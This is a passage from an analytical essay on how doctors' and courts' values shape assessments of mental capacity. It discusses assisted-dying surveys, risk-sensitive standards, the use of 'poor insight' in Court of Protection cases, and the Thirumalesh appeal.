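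It makes intuitive sense that people who care about rules would apply one rule throughout, and that a doctor who worries about her image may fear being blamed for a death. In the model, the American survey is mostly about *r*, whereas the Swiss survey is about the 0.3, which sets how strongly the required level responds to harm. A doctor could apply a steep scale equally to choices she likes and choices she dislikes. The Swiss result therefore suggests that a patient's chance of passing may depend on the doctor's personality, but it doesn't show that disagreement with the patient's choice affected any assessment.

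Lynøe and colleagues report that 22.4 per cent of the Swiss doctors did not recognise any influence of their values on their capacity judgements, while 51.5 per cent thought their values had rather little influence and 26.1 per cent rather much or very much. One other figure in the article is best ignored because the numbers don't match. It is the 15.9 per cent who would find a patient capable only if they were personally convinced that assisted suicide was her best option, which would be the outcome approach in its purest form. The article gives their number as 143, the same as for the 22.4 per cent. But the other percentages fit a total of 637 doctors, and 15.9 per cent of 637 is about 101, so one of the numbers must be wrong or refer to a different group.

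A companion survey by Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2014), *Medical decision-making capacity*, found Swiss doctors divided on whether capacity should depend on risk. Only about 22 per cent of the 3,500 doctors they contacted replied.

Another way to separate values from assessment is to tell doctors that the patient has capacity and see what they do. In *Compulsory Interventions in Severe and Persistent Mental Illness*, Swiss psychiatrists considered patients whose capacity two experts had independently confirmed. Some still opposed the patient's decision, and some seemed not to believe that the patient had capacity. Only about a tenth of the country's psychiatrists responded.

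A doctor can object to a choice without denying that the patient is able to make it. *Compulsory Psychiatric Admission in a Patient With Metastatic Breast Cancer* mentions a Swiss survey in which about half of the psychiatrists did not support assisted suicide for people with severe and persistent mental illness, even when they had capacity. A doctor who accepts that a patient has capacity but won't help her is refusing a service, whereas one who says she lacks capacity takes the decision away from her, and she can't simply look for another doctor who will help.

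### What happened to actual patients

All these surveys record attitudes, so they do not show what happened to any patient. A psychiatrist who tells researchers that he wants very strict standards might apply ordinary ones when assessing a suffering patient. To find out, researchers would have to compare the findings that doctors with different values reach on similar patients.

Researchers can collect that sort of data. In *Physician-related determinants of medical end-of-life decisions*, Bopp, Penders and colleagues (2018) took a random sample of 8,963 deaths registered in Switzerland and sent questionnaires to the certifying doctors. They asked about the decisions made at the end of each life and about the doctor's own outlook on life, and received 5,328 replies. A similar study of capacity findings could test whether the attitudes in the surveys affect capacity assessments in practice.

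Swedish abortion decisions provide a historical example with real outcomes, though they concern credibility rather than capacity. From 1946, a woman in Sweden could have an abortion on social grounds if two doctors, usually a gynaecologist and a psychiatrist, believed her account of how having the baby would affect her life. Until 1964, most women who applied on these grounds were refused. The number of abortions rose considerably over the next ten years, before a more liberal law came into force in 1975. Lynøe and colleagues think it unlikely that women suddenly became more truthful, and conclude that the doctors' values had changed.

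They are probably right about much of the rise. Women may also have learned what to say, and more of them may have applied once they heard that others had succeeded. But if values explain a good part of the rise, doctors can refuse most people in one decade and approve most in the next under the same legal test, while believing throughout that they are judging facts.

### Assessors who sympathise with the choice

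The same model also predicts the opposite bias. An assessor who sees little harm in assisted dying sets a low threshold for capacity, and may find capacity in a patient who lacks it because of depression. There is much less evidence about this bias.

The psychiatrist with the "much lower threshold" is one example, though not one specifically about assisted dying. Kane and colleagues also describe psychiatrists assessing patients who wanted to stop treatment and might be depressed, such as an older patient who wished to end dialysis. The psychiatrists asked themselves whether the decision seemed "understandable" and how they might feel in the same circumstances. An assessor who would want to die in the patient's place could easily stop looking for depression too soon, which would be the outcome approach applied in the patient's favour.

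Many doctors would want the option of euthanasia for themselves. When researchers asked 1,157 doctors in several countries to imagine having advanced cancer, the share who thought euthanasia would be a good or very good option ranged from 37.9 per cent in Italy to 80.8 per cent in Belgium. The share was higher where the law allows both euthanasia and assisted suicide. Doctors who assess real requests therefore tend to work where their colleagues see the least harm in granting them. Sympathy for the choice could affect their findings about capacity, but the survey doesn't show that it has. Some evidence points the other way, since doctors have rejected most of the requests for assisted suicide that researchers have traced among depressed patients.

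Doctors in other fields have misreported findings out of sympathy for patients. Sweden prohibited sterilisation for family planning until 1975, and Lynøe and colleagues describe doctors who helped women get around the ban by recording a medical or eugenic reason instead. The doctors did this deliberately, and many people would say they were right. A doctor who thinks a dying patient is being kept alive cruelly might feel justified in doing the same on a capacity form.

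The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because these mistakes are unusually hard to detect. If a depressed patient dies in the way she asked to, nobody can reassess her or see whether she would have recovered and changed her mind. Researchers could study the bias safely by showing the same recorded interviews to assessors whose views on assisted dying are known, and telling some that the patient wants to die and others that she wants to continue treatment.

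### Letting objectors opt out

An assessor with strong views can hand the case to someone else. One of the psychiatrists interviewed by Kane and colleagues did this with late terminations of pregnancy. The psychiatrist expected personal beliefs to influence the assessment and admitted being somewhat tempted to carry it out anyway, because doing so might save a baby's life, but decided not to. This seems honourable, and it surely protects the individual patient.

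It also changes who is left. In the American survey, about 98 psychiatrists thought assisted suicide was never acceptable, and 60 of them thought that psychiatrists should not take part in these assessments. If everyone who held that view had stayed away, opponents would have fallen from 34 per cent of the possible assessors to about 18 per cent. With two examiners chosen at random, the chance that neither was an opponent would have gone up from 43 to 68 per cent. (This assumes that psychiatrists who called it unethical would actually have refused, which the survey didn't ask.)

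Nobody knows whether opting out makes findings more accurate, because nobody knows which group was making more mistakes. Psychiatrists who believe that assisted dying is wrong also have a reason of conscience to withdraw, since taking part might make them complicit, while enthusiasts have no such reason and may be especially willing to take the case. The opponents who stay may also be unusual. Of the 38 or so in the survey who did not think taking part was unethical, 28 wanted a psychiatric assessment in every case, and the group as a whole still wanted stricter standards than their colleagues.

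A fairer rule would ask assessors with strong views on either side not to take part. It would be hard to enforce, because those in favour may not think their views are strong, and a small hospital could be left with no psychiatrist to do the assessment.

### The case for a risk-sensitive standard

Many philosophers think the level of ability an assessment demands should vary with *r*, although so far this has looked like a fault.

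Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that take a side on this question. Twenty-two supported raising the required ability when the risk is greater, twelve supported raising only the required evidence, and seven supported neither. Several writers appear more than once, so these counts don't show how many writers hold each view.

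In 1986, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known defence of the view that the standard for capacity should depend partly on how much harm the patient's choice could do her. Suppose a confused patient refuses antibiotics and the doctor wrongly accepts her refusal. If she has a mild throat infection, she will have a sore throat for a few more days, but if she has meningitis, she may die. It seems sensible to require less ability for refusing treatment in the first case.

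A single level for all decisions could also be worse for patients. A level high enough for refusing treatment for meningitis would deny many people with mild dementia the right to refuse a throat lozenge, while a level low enough for lozenges would let some people die of refusals they didn't understand. Brock and others add that no one has found a natural point on the scale of ability where capacity begins, so anyone who sets a fixed level must also rely on something other than ability.

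The most common argument in the review, found in 17 of the 41 publications, was that risk-sensitive standards match what doctors, courts or ordinary people already do. This argument is weak because the question is whether they ought to do it.

### The case against

The philosopher Mark Wicclair made the main objection in 1991. A patient has to understand what will happen with and without an operation to refuse it sensibly, and she has to understand exactly the same things to accept it sensibly, so it is odd to say that she is able to accept but unable to refuse. Yet the model gave this result for Mrs Pryce and the care home.

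Some defenders think the oddity is worth accepting, and others say that accepting and refusing are separate decisions. Govert den Hartogh, whom Berens and Kim quote, gives a better reply. A refusal may give the doctor a reason to assess the patient's capacity when an acceptance would not, but the finding must apply to both accepting and refusing. So if Mrs Pryce lacks the capacity to refuse the care home, she also lacks the capacity to agree to it.

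Wicclair also warned that people who believe in overriding patients for their own good could set standards "arbitrarily and unattainably high". In the model, if the 0.3 became 0.6, the most harmful choice would require an ability of 1.1 on a scale that stops at 1, so nobody would qualify to make it. Doctors could then promise never to overrule a capable patient and still overrule anyone who made that choice. Wicclair also worried that the standard for patients who agree could be set so low that they would pass whatever their mental state.

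Defenders of the sliding scale answer that the outcome is only one factor, and that a person with enough ability can still be found to have capacity to make a terrible choice. This is correct if the scale is moderate, but it depends on how steeply the required ability rises with risk, which published accounts rarely specify.

The disagreement is partly about how to define capacity. Seventeen of the publications in the review treated it as depending partly on circumstances outside the person, such as risk, and 16 of those supported varying the level of ability required. Nine treated it purely as a matter of the person's abilities, and none of those supported a variable level. For a patient, the definition matters less than whether she gets to decide, which depends on the level her assessor uses.

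### How English law deals with risk

English judges used to support a sliding scale openly. In 1992 Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, argue that the Mental Capacity Act does not take this approach. The Law Commission, the law reform body whose work led to the Act, came to doubt that a grave decision requires "greater capacity". It thought an understanding in broad terms should be enough for every decision.

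On their account, the law also rules out demanding stronger proof for graver decisions. In 2008 the House of Lords held, in a child protection case, that the balance of probabilities does not change with the seriousness of the consequences, and the Court of Protection has followed that ruling. Suppose the consultant is 60 per cent sure that Mrs Pryce has capacity. Under the Act she keeps the decision about going home, whereas a rule that required him to be 74 per cent sure would take it from her even though he thinks she can probably make it.

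Risk still indirectly affects how much a person must understand, because they must understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision, and dangerous decisions often have more of them. Shipsides and colleagues imagine two men recovering from head injuries who each want to make a risky investment. One is staking a small part of his savings, while the other is staking nearly everything and so must also understand that he might be unable to pay for his future care. Even if their abilities are identical, the first man could have capacity and the second could lack it. Each man must understand the consequences of both investing and not investing, so the amount he has to understand doesn't depend on which he chooses.

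This removes the asymmetry between accepting and refusing, but it doesn't always match the danger. Refusing a simple operation that would save your life is very dangerous but not at all complicated. The assessor also has some freedom over which consequences to ask about, and in how much detail. If the consultant dislikes Mrs Pryce's plan, he can ask about falls, gas, tablets, infections, loneliness and the stairs, but ask only one question about what she would lose by leaving her home.

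The law is also less strict outside court, where nearly all assessments take place. Section 5 requires only a reasonable belief that the person lacks capacity, and Shipsides and colleagues accept that this threshold will be low in an emergency, when acting could save a life and there is little time to investigate.

### A better assessment instead of a higher level

According to Shipsides and colleagues, the effort that goes into the assessment should rise with the risk of the choice. They rely partly on a case from Ukraine in which a man with signs of a mental disorder kept refusing life-saving treatment and died after his doctors accepted his refusals without question. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2013 that his right to life had been violated, because the doctors should have established whether he had the capacity to refuse.

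Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, defends this idea on philosophical grounds. He starts from Thomas Douglas's argument that doctors should ask for more evidence of ability from patients who refuse, because wrongly respecting a refusal usually does more harm than wrongly respecting an acceptance. Pugh replies that this leaves out the harm of wrongly overriding a capable patient, which also grows with the stakes. Changing the level required makes one kind of mistake less likely but the other more likely.

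In an invented example, 100 patients refuse treatment, 50 with capacity and 50 without. An interview that is wrong about one patient in five in each group produces 10 false findings of incapacity and 10 missed incapacities. If the hospital raises the required level of ability, it might cut the missed incapacities to 5 but increase the false findings to 20. If it instead uses a more thorough assessment that is wrong about one patient in ten in each group, it gets 5 of each error.

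Pugh would therefore keep the required level of ability constant and require better evidence for riskier choices. In his adaptation of the Code's case of Mr Elliott, Mr Elliott had recently agreed to move into a care home on his daughter's advice, but then broke his leg and changed his mind. A specialist might find that he isn't depressed after all, which would prevent a false finding of incapacity. His daughter might say that he has never talked like this before, which could prevent the assessor from missing a real incapacity.

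Hospitals can't assess every decision this thoroughly, because doing so takes up staff time, tires the patient and may make her doubt her own mind. The philosopher Ian Wilks had earlier objected that checking less carefully amounts to lowering the standard, just as an easier exam does. Pugh answers that an easy exam lets through students who haven't learned the subject, but doesn't change what it means to have learned it. He seems right, and the distinction is useful in practice because an assessor who follows it and is unsure about a risky choice will find out more, whereas one using a sliding scale would fail the patient.

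Extra effort can turn into a search for something wrong. If the consultant keeps interviewing Mrs Pryce until she slips up, the risk of a false finding of incapacity grows with each attempt, as it did for the refusers whom staff retested every week. The additional evidence has to be able to count for her as well as against her, and he should weigh all of it together.

### Whose idea of harm counts

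The law professor Elyn Saks summed up the problem with sliding scales by asking "who is to define harm?" Sticking to facts, such as the chance of a bad fall within a year, may not solve it, because values can influence estimates of fact too. Lynøe and colleagues describe Swedish doctors whom researchers asked about hymen restoration, a superficial operation that some young women request because they fear violence if they don't bleed on their wedding night. Doctors who would never perform it said that it was risky and didn't work, while those who might perform it said that it was simple, safe and effective. Their beliefs about the risks may have come first, but it would be surprising if trained doctors honestly differed that much about such a minor operation.

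Another answer is to use the patient's own values. Mrs Pryce thinks losing her home would be worse than a fall, so *r* is low and she passes. This works well for her but badly for a patient with severe depression, who may see no harm in dying. That patient's *r* would be zero, so the person who most needs a careful assessment would face the lowest standard. The assessor could instead use the values the patient held before she became ill, provided somebody knows what they were and she hasn't changed her mind for good reasons.

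A hospital could also fix *r* in advance for each kind of decision. It might set 0.8 for any refusal of life-saving treatment and 0.3 for any discharge home with a risk of falls, and apply the same figure whichever option the patient prefers. The list would be crude and would reflect the values of whoever wrote it. But patients and their families could read and challenge it, and the consultant could not raise the figure out of dislike for Mrs Pryce's plan. At 0.3 the required level is 0.59, and she just passes.

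No version keeps values out of *r* altogether, because calling something a harm is a value judgement. Even a fixed level of ability reflects somebody's view of how much protection people need. The versions differ in how much damage a biased estimate can do. If *r* sets the required ability, Mrs Pryce loses her home because of the consultant's 0.8. If *r* only sets how carefully he must assess her, the same 0.8 might lead to a second interview on a better day and a visit to her kitchen with an occupational therapist, who could see whether she remembers to turn off the gas.

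## How the person's answers are interpreted

Even if the required level of ability were fixed, the consultant would still have to decide how much ability Mrs Pryce's answers show. When he asks about falling again, she says that she fell once and that everybody falls. She may not grasp that a second fall is likely, or she may understand this and not want to give him a reason to keep her out of her kitchen. Her answer fits both explanations, so the consultant has to choose one, and his opinion of her plan can affect which he chooses.

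### From a shrug to a failed test

Suppose the assessor writes in his notes that Mrs Pryce "minimises the risk of falls". In his summary, he changes this to "poor insight into her care needs". On the capacity form, he accepts that she can understand and retain information and communicate her decision, but he writes "no, due to poor insight" next to using or weighing information. He has learned nothing new about her between the first note and the form, but he has turned something she said into a defect in her mind.

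Insight is a psychiatric term for awareness of one's own illness or needs. Case (2016) notes in *Dangerous Liaisons?* that the word appears in neither the Mental Capacity Act nor its Code. Psychiatrists first used it mainly for people with psychosis who did not realise they were ill, and later extended it to dementia, stroke, brain injury and anorexia. In the 1930s the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis defined it as "a correct attitude to morbid change in oneself", which leaves the doctor to decide which attitude is correct. Anthony David's well-known 1990 analysis divides insight into three parts: knowing that one is mentally ill, recognising strange experiences as symptoms, and complying with treatment. An assessor who uses David's definition cannot treat poor insight as independent evidence about a refusal of treatment, because refusing treatment is already part of what David means by poor insight.

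Mrs Pryce's shrug should count for little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the consultant is 40 per cent sure that she lacks capacity before he asks about falls. Among patients who want to go home, 80 per cent of those who lack capacity play down the risk, but so do 60 per cent of those who have it, because they are arguing to go home. Her shrug should then raise his figure only to 47 per cent, which is still below half, so she keeps the decision. If he instead counts the shrug as three separate findings of equal weight (minimising, poor insight and failure to weigh), he reaches 61 per cent and she loses the decision.

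The same shrug would be stronger evidence of incapacity if she had already agreed to the care home. Capable patients who have agreed have little reason to hide the risk, so perhaps only 20 per cent of them would play it down, and his estimate of the chance that she lacks capacity should rise from 40 to 73 per cent. Playing down a risk is therefore weaker evidence of incapacity in people who oppose the plan, and they are also the people staff are most likely to assess.

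What people say also depends on what they think the conversation is for. O'Keeffe and Donnelly (2024), in *Informed consent for capacity assessment*, describe a 2020 case in which a capacity assessor introduced himself as someone assessing care and support needs. Mr Justice Hayden held that failing to explain the real purpose would probably be fatal to the assessor's conclusion, or at least gravely undermine it. This seems right, because someone who thinks she is negotiating how many carers she must put up with will naturally say she needs very few.

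### Twenty-nine patients on three wards

*Homeward bound or bound for a home?* (Emmett, Poole and colleagues, 2013) compared the law with what hospital staff did. Over nine months in 2008 and 2009, the researchers observed three wards in two hospitals in the north of England and conducted long interviews. They studied 29 patients with dementia or similar problems who were waiting to leave hospital. Staff said they knew the legal standards, but they did not routinely apply them when judging whether a patient could decide where to live. Case quotes the study's finding that assessors who disagreed with a patient were "prone to interpret the decision as lacking insight" and therefore to conclude that the patient lacked capacity.

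*Going home?* (Poole, Bond and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper from the same project, drew on 92 interviews, four focus groups and the patients' records. Staff judged that 13 of the 29 patients had capacity and 16 lacked it. Nine of the 13 went home, compared with one of the 16. Staff considered 20 of the cases borderline, and those split evenly.

One of the borderline patients was Mr Collier, aged 74, who lived alone in a squalid house and wanted to go back. He refused carers, and when a social worker suggested sheltered housing he said not just yet. The social worker thought that he had "quite a good façade" but that he could not understand what was safe. According to Poole and colleagues, the staff took his resistance for a lack of insight serious enough to affect his capacity. He went into residential care, and at a later interview he said he felt "tricked".

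Mr Collier had the highest average score of any patient on the standard memory and thinking test, 28 out of 30. This doesn't prove that he had capacity, since some people with brain disease test well and still cannot run a household. The social worker may have seen this difficulty in him. But once an assessor regards good answers as a façade, it is hard to see what Mr Collier could have said to help his case.

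Mrs Gardiner, who was 79, got a different reading. The decision on her form was whether to accept residential care. The consultant recorded that she admitted her memory was not so good now and was afraid to live alone, and he marked her as able to do all four parts of the test. A psychiatric nurse who saw her separately thought she could not retain information, and noted that she claimed to have been out for her groceries that morning. Mrs Gardiner had recurrent infections, so her abilities may really have varied between the two interviews. Still, she could show the consultant that she understood the risks by agreeing with him about them. Mr Collier could hardly have done the same without giving up his argument. (In the end the staff judged that Mrs Gardiner had capacity, and she went home.)

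Hughes, the psychiatrist who led the project, later said in evidence published by the Northern Ireland Assembly that a patient who did not seem to recognise the risks of going home was likely to be found to lack capacity.

The researchers were on the wards while staff were assessing capacity, so the research is good evidence of how staff reasoned, but it doesn't reliably show how many findings were wrong because nobody independently assessed the patients. The link between the findings and where patients went doesn't help much, because a finding of incapacity lets other people choose where the patient goes. Poole and colleagues also say that they sympathised with protecting the rights of people with dementia. The Act was still new at the time, so practice on those wards may have changed.

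### Insight in the Court of Protection

Court judgments also show how a person's answers are interpreted, because judges have to publish their reasons. Case searched for judgments from 2007 to 2015 and found 57 health and welfare cases that discussed capacity in detail. About a third mentioned the person's lack of insight, some only in passing and others repeatedly. Just over half of the expert witnesses were psychiatrists, which may be why the word "insight" is so common. These cases were disputed in court, so the proportion for ordinary assessments could be quite different.

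The judges did not all treat the word the same way. The table covers five cases that Case discusses and one from 2017 that O'Keeffe and Donnelly describe.

| Judgment | What was in dispute | Evidence about insight | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PH v A Local Authority* (2011) | Whether he could choose to leave a residential home | Poor insight into his needs and the risks outside | He lacked capacity |
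| *Islington v QR* | Whether she could turn down a supported tenancy | She did not believe she had schizophrenia | She lacked capacity for this decision |
| *Heart of England v JB* | Whether she could decide about an amputation | She did not believe she had schizophrenia, and played down risks | She had capacity |
| *Wandsworth v IA* | Whether he could decide on treatment, care and money | He played down his problems and was obstructive | He had capacity |
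| *CC v KK* (2012) | Whether she could choose to go back to her bungalow | She overused an emergency lifeline | Nobody had proved that she lacked capacity |
| *Wandsworth v M* (2017) | Whether a boy of nearly 18 could choose to live with his mother | "Lack of insight" and "inflexibility of thought" | The assessment was not rigorous enough |

PH had Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that damages the brain. His partner had driven him to the home on the pretence that his stay would be temporary, and he had phoned the police several times asking them to rescue him. Two GPs, a psychiatrist and a social worker gave evidence about his limited insight, but the judgment contains no sign that anyone defined the term. In wording close to the consultant's form for Mrs Pryce, the social worker stated that "due to PH's limited insight" he did not appear to be retaining information about where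 he should live. The social worker was using poor insight to explain a failure on a completely different part of the test.

An independent psychiatrist, Dr Rickards, disagreed with the other four. PH had told him nothing bad about going home and almost nothing good about the residential home. Dr Rickards thought PH found these things very difficult to talk about because he was so anxious to leave. Mr Justice Baker preferred the other witnesses' evidence. Case does not argue that the judge reached the wrong result, and Huntington's disease can make people unaware of their own decline. She objects that the term "poor insight" could mean either that PH was unaware in this way or that he was simply arguing his case, and that it did not distinguish between the two.

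The following year the same judge decided *CC v KK*, the bungalow case in which he warned about the pull towards protection. He thought the woman had shown insight because she gave a lucid account of her journey to court and knew what her carers did and what help she had been offered at home. Experience and care evidently don't prevent professionals from taking the wrong approach. Emmett (2012) notes in *The significance of capacity assessments for care and residence decisions* that those who did so in this case included a consultant psychiatrist with 21 years' experience, whose assessment the judge called conscientious and careful.

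In *Islington v QR*, the facts that QR had to understand included one she disputed. She had schizophrenia, and the terms on which she lived outside hospital ruled out living independently. She did not want to give up her council flat, hoped to return to it one day, and disliked all three supported homes on offer. If she could not live on her own, she preferred to stay in her current placement. The court adopted a psychiatrist's list of eight pieces of relevant information, including that she had to live in accommodation with 24-hour support because of her mental illness. QR did not believe she had the illness, so she could not accept that item, and the judge concluded that she did not understand the purpose of the tenancy.

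QR was intelligent, and nobody doubted that she had the capacity to conduct the court case. Case argues that she understood that the tenancy was meant to provide supervision and treatment, and simply disagreed that she needed them. There was also evidence that she would probably have made the same decision even if she had accepted the diagnosis. Her reasons included the size of the rooms and a fear of sexual violence, which her psychiatric team took seriously. A defender of the judgment could say that the test under the Act is whether she was able to decide, and that someone who cannot decide may still make the choice a capable person would make. But the court then needed evidence that she could not weigh the options, and her disbelief in a diagnosis that might not have changed her choice seems rather weak evidence of that.

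In *Wandsworth v IA*, IA had diabetes and an old head injury. Counsel for the Official Solicitor, who represents people in these proceedings, accepted that IA appeared to understand and weigh the information and to reach a reasoned decision. But IA did not stick to his position afterwards, and counsel argued that this showed a lack of insight and damage to the brain functions that control planning. The argument has some basis, since some people with head injuries talk sensibly about a plan and then can't carry it out, but people who are angry with a hospital also become uncooperative. Mr Justice Cobb put IA's outbursts down to frustration at the slow proceedings and at how little part he could take in them, and found that IA had capacity.

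The judges who resisted the inference did so mainly by looking for an ordinary explanation. In *Heart of England v JB* the judge accepted that JB lacked insight into her schizophrenia, but said that avoiding the subject and playing down risks were "understandable human ways of dealing with her predicament". In *Wandsworth v M*, Mr Justice Hayden rejected the assessment of the boy's capacity even though the interim order required only reason to believe that the boy lacked it, a lower standard than the balance of probabilities.

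### Disbelieving the doctors

In 2023, the Court of Protection had to rule on whether a person is unable to make a decision if she knows exactly what her doctors think but does not believe it. *Wish to die trying to live* (Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore, 2025) recounts the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, whom the court at first called only ST. She was 19 and had a rare mitochondrial disease, which affects how cells produce energy. She had spent a year in intensive care on a ventilator and regular dialysis after catching COVID-19 and going into respiratory arrest.

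Her hospital said the disease was killing her and proposed to stop dialysis and give palliative care. She thought her breathing problems came from long COVID and wanted to try experimental treatment in the United States or Canada. She put her chance of some recovery at no more than 50 per cent and told the court, "I want to die trying to live."

Two consultant psychiatrists examined her and found no disturbance of her mind or brain. One called her view of her chances a fixed and false belief, but thought it came from a hope her whole family shared. The other said she simply held a different opinion. Mrs Justice Roberts nevertheless found that she lacked capacity, reasoning that someone who does not believe information does not truly understand it and cannot use or weigh it.

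To meet the Act's requirement of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, the judge pointed to the patient's youth, her long illness and the stress she was under. O'Keeffe and Donnelly quote the judge as adding that her "complete inability to accept the medical reality" was itself probably the result of an impairment or disturbance. The judge therefore treated her disbelief as both the inability and evidence of its cause. If courts generally reasoned like this, the requirement of an impairment would protect very few people who firmly disagree with their doctors.

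Sudiksha Thirumalesh died of a cardiac arrest in September 2023, before the court could consider her treatment. Her doctors seem to have been right about how ill she was, but she could have been wrong about that and still had capacity, as many hopeful patients do. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the finding that she lacked capacity. Lady Justice King held that belief is not an absolute requirement, although its absence may show that someone cannot make the decision. The appeal judges also criticised Mrs Justice Roberts for preferring the treating doctors' evidence to that of the two psychiatrists without explaining why.

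The ruling does not make disbelief irrelevant, and both sides in the appeal accepted that a false belief can affect a person's ability to understand or weigh information. Courts and assessors still have to work out when it does. Wellesley and colleagues give three reasons for caution:

- What people believe depends partly on what they value, as hope and religious faith show.
- People partly choose their beliefs. The trial judge herself said that the patient "refuses to contemplate" her prognosis, which suggests a decision more than an inability.
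- If relatives with healthy minds hold the same belief, a disease of the patient's mind is probably not needed to explain it.

The third reason is the most useful to an assessor, who can check it by talking to the family. It is less help to an eccentric person with no relatives, and a family can share a delusion. The second reason is shakier because philosophers disagree about how far anyone can choose what to believe, and people also say that a man "refuses to accept" something when he is unable to. Wellesley and colleagues acknowledge the debate and rely only on the claim that some beliefs are partly under our control.

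They also argue that the hospital contested the wrong question. A patient with capacity can refuse any treatment but cannot insist on one that her doctors believe has no prospect of success. So the hospital could have asked a court whether it had to continue dialysis without first arguing that the patient lacked capacity.

Case suggests a more generous rule, under which a patient may only need to understand that other people think she is ill or think the risks are too high. This would have helped QR. But the woman with gangrenous feet would also pass, because she can repeat her surgeons' view even though she doesn't believe it. Most people would want a test that distinguishes her from Sudiksha Thirumalesh.

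### Illnesses that change what people believe and value

Some beliefs plainly show incapacity. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, describes a woman who refused an emergency caesarean because she denied that she was pregnant. Another woman, who had two adult children, refused a hysterectomy she needed because she thought she was childless and wanted children. Her reasoning was sound, since wanting children is an excellent reason to refuse a hysterectomy. An assessor who considered only her reasoning, and not her false belief, would have found that she had capacity.

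The functional test may not always be able to identify such people without looking at the content of their beliefs. *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Banner and Szmukler, 2013) discusses the case of a man who refuses life-saving treatment because he has a paranoid delusion that it will hurt him. One clinician could say that he weighs the information and draws a logical conclusion, another could say that he fails to appreciate the facts, and both could claim to be following the criteria.

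This problem is not rare in psychiatry. Szmukler worked on a study of recently admitted psychiatric inpatients. Of those who lacked capacity, 60 per cent plainly did not understand the proposed treatment, could not remember the information long enough to decide, or could not choose. The finding for the other 40 per cent must have been based on something harder to observe, presumably how they weighed the information or whether they thought it applied to them.

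Banner argues that judging whether someone "uses or weighs" information always involves a view about how they ought to respond to it. If you tell a man that a lorry is ignoring the red light and he steps in front of it, you conclude that he did not use what you told him. You can't see his reasoning, so your conclusion depends on assuming that he wants to live. Banner seems right that no checklist can remove the need for such a view. Her position also explains why the assessor's attitude is so hard to keep out, because the assessor needs some idea of a reasonable response before noticing that one is missing.

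In one of her own examples, a woman with depression and borderline personality disorder refused food to the point that her life was in danger, and explained her reasons clearly. A Court of Appeal judge said that her "very self-awareness and acute self-analysis" made him doubt that her choice was a true one. Her insight counted against her, even though PH had lost partly because he had too little. The judge may have been right that her illness was driving the refusal, but he needed some other way to show it.

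The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins proposed in 2024 that a patient who passes the ordinary test can still lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good, and she also has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely (summarised in Harcarik, Kim and Millum, *The ability to value*, 2024). Hawkins's examples are a patient with anorexia and a grieving patient, who both think clearly enough but are giving up a life they would later have valued.

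The proposal deals with the anorexia case better than the standard test does, but assessors who applied it carelessly could also use it to remove Mrs Pryce from her home. The consultant thinks that going home is a serious mistake, and dementia makes such mistakes more likely. The proposal protects her by requiring that the mistake be about her own good. If she has loved her kitchen for fifty years, there is no good evidence that she would regret choosing it over somebody else's lounge.

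Harcarik and colleagues propose leaving the patient's welfare out of the capacity test and adding a fifth ability, the ability to value, to the four used in the United States. They divide this ability into four parts that can fail separately.

| Part of the ability | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Having values | A severely depressed patient does not care whether she lives or dies, and refuses only because refusing takes no effort |
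| Having access to them | A patient wants a treatment but is so terrified of needles that nothing else registers |
| Reasoning with them | A patient with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker whenever he talks to a reassuring senior doctor, and refuses when a junior comes to fetch him |
| Acting on the result | A person with an addiction decides not to use drugs and then gives in to an impulse |

An impairment of this kind would justify a finding of incapacity only if it were substantial and some dysfunction of the mind or brain explained it. Having strange values would not be enough on its own.

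This is an improvement on "poor insight", because an assessor would have to say which part had failed and give evidence for it. It would also make sense of the argument about IA, who supposedly decided well and then could not act on his decision. But Harcarik and colleagues do not say how much impairment counts as substantial, and leave that to the assessor's experience and judgement. This matters for the man with the pacemaker, who may have been too disturbed to hold on to a decision, or may have trusted one doctor and not the other. His doctors might never have asked which explanation was right if he had kept agreeing.

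### What happens when only the choice changes

Cases from the wards and the courts cannot show how much of this comes from the choice itself, because people who choose differently usually give different answers too. Mr Collier and Mrs Gardiner disagreed about going home, but they also had different homes and memories. Sjöstrand and colleagues' research on psychiatrists has the same problem, since the patients who refused treatment may also have reasoned less well.

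An experiment with recorded interviews, like the one suggested for assisted dying, could remove the doubt. Every assessor would get the same answers from Mrs Pryce, but whether she chooses her house or the care home would vary at random. Any difference between the two groups of assessors would come from the choice. Some assessors would defend that difference as a response to risk, so it would not necessarily be an error. To test this defence, the researchers could include two equally dangerous choices, only one of which professionals recommend.

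In *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) describe their study, which varied the choice in this way but tested members of the public. Participants in the United States read about a character who would fail most standard tests of capacity because of mental decline. The character asked either for treatment or to go without it. Most participants would have followed the request, whichever it was. They were more likely to want to follow it if they thought the character's "true self", psychologists' term for who someone is deep down, was still the same.

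This suggests that people do not automatically discount the wishes of someone with a damaged mind when she refuses treatment. But the participants were deciding whether to follow a wish, not whether the character had capacity. They also knew they would not have to explain a death to a coroner. The majorities in the two versions could still differ considerably in size. The link with the true self is only a correlation, so some people may have approved of the request first and then decided that it sounded like the real person.

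Toomey and colleagues offer their findings partly as a comment on Hawkins. She would sometimes overrule people who think clearly but are not being themselves, while their participants would often respect the choices of people who cannot think clearly but are still themselves. A rule based entirely on the true self would help Mrs Pryce, whose wish to live in her own kitchen is very much in character. It would work poorly for anyone whose character the assessor has never known, or who has sincerely changed their mind in old age.

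### Evidence other than the choice

Banner and Szmukler start from the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can understand people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and coherent. A single odd belief is not surprising on this view, since everybody has some. An assessor who takes this approach first looks for an interpretation that makes sense of what the person says. The assessor has grounds to suspect that illness is distorting the person's thinking if a belief contradicts plain facts or conflicts with nearly everything else the person believes and cares about.

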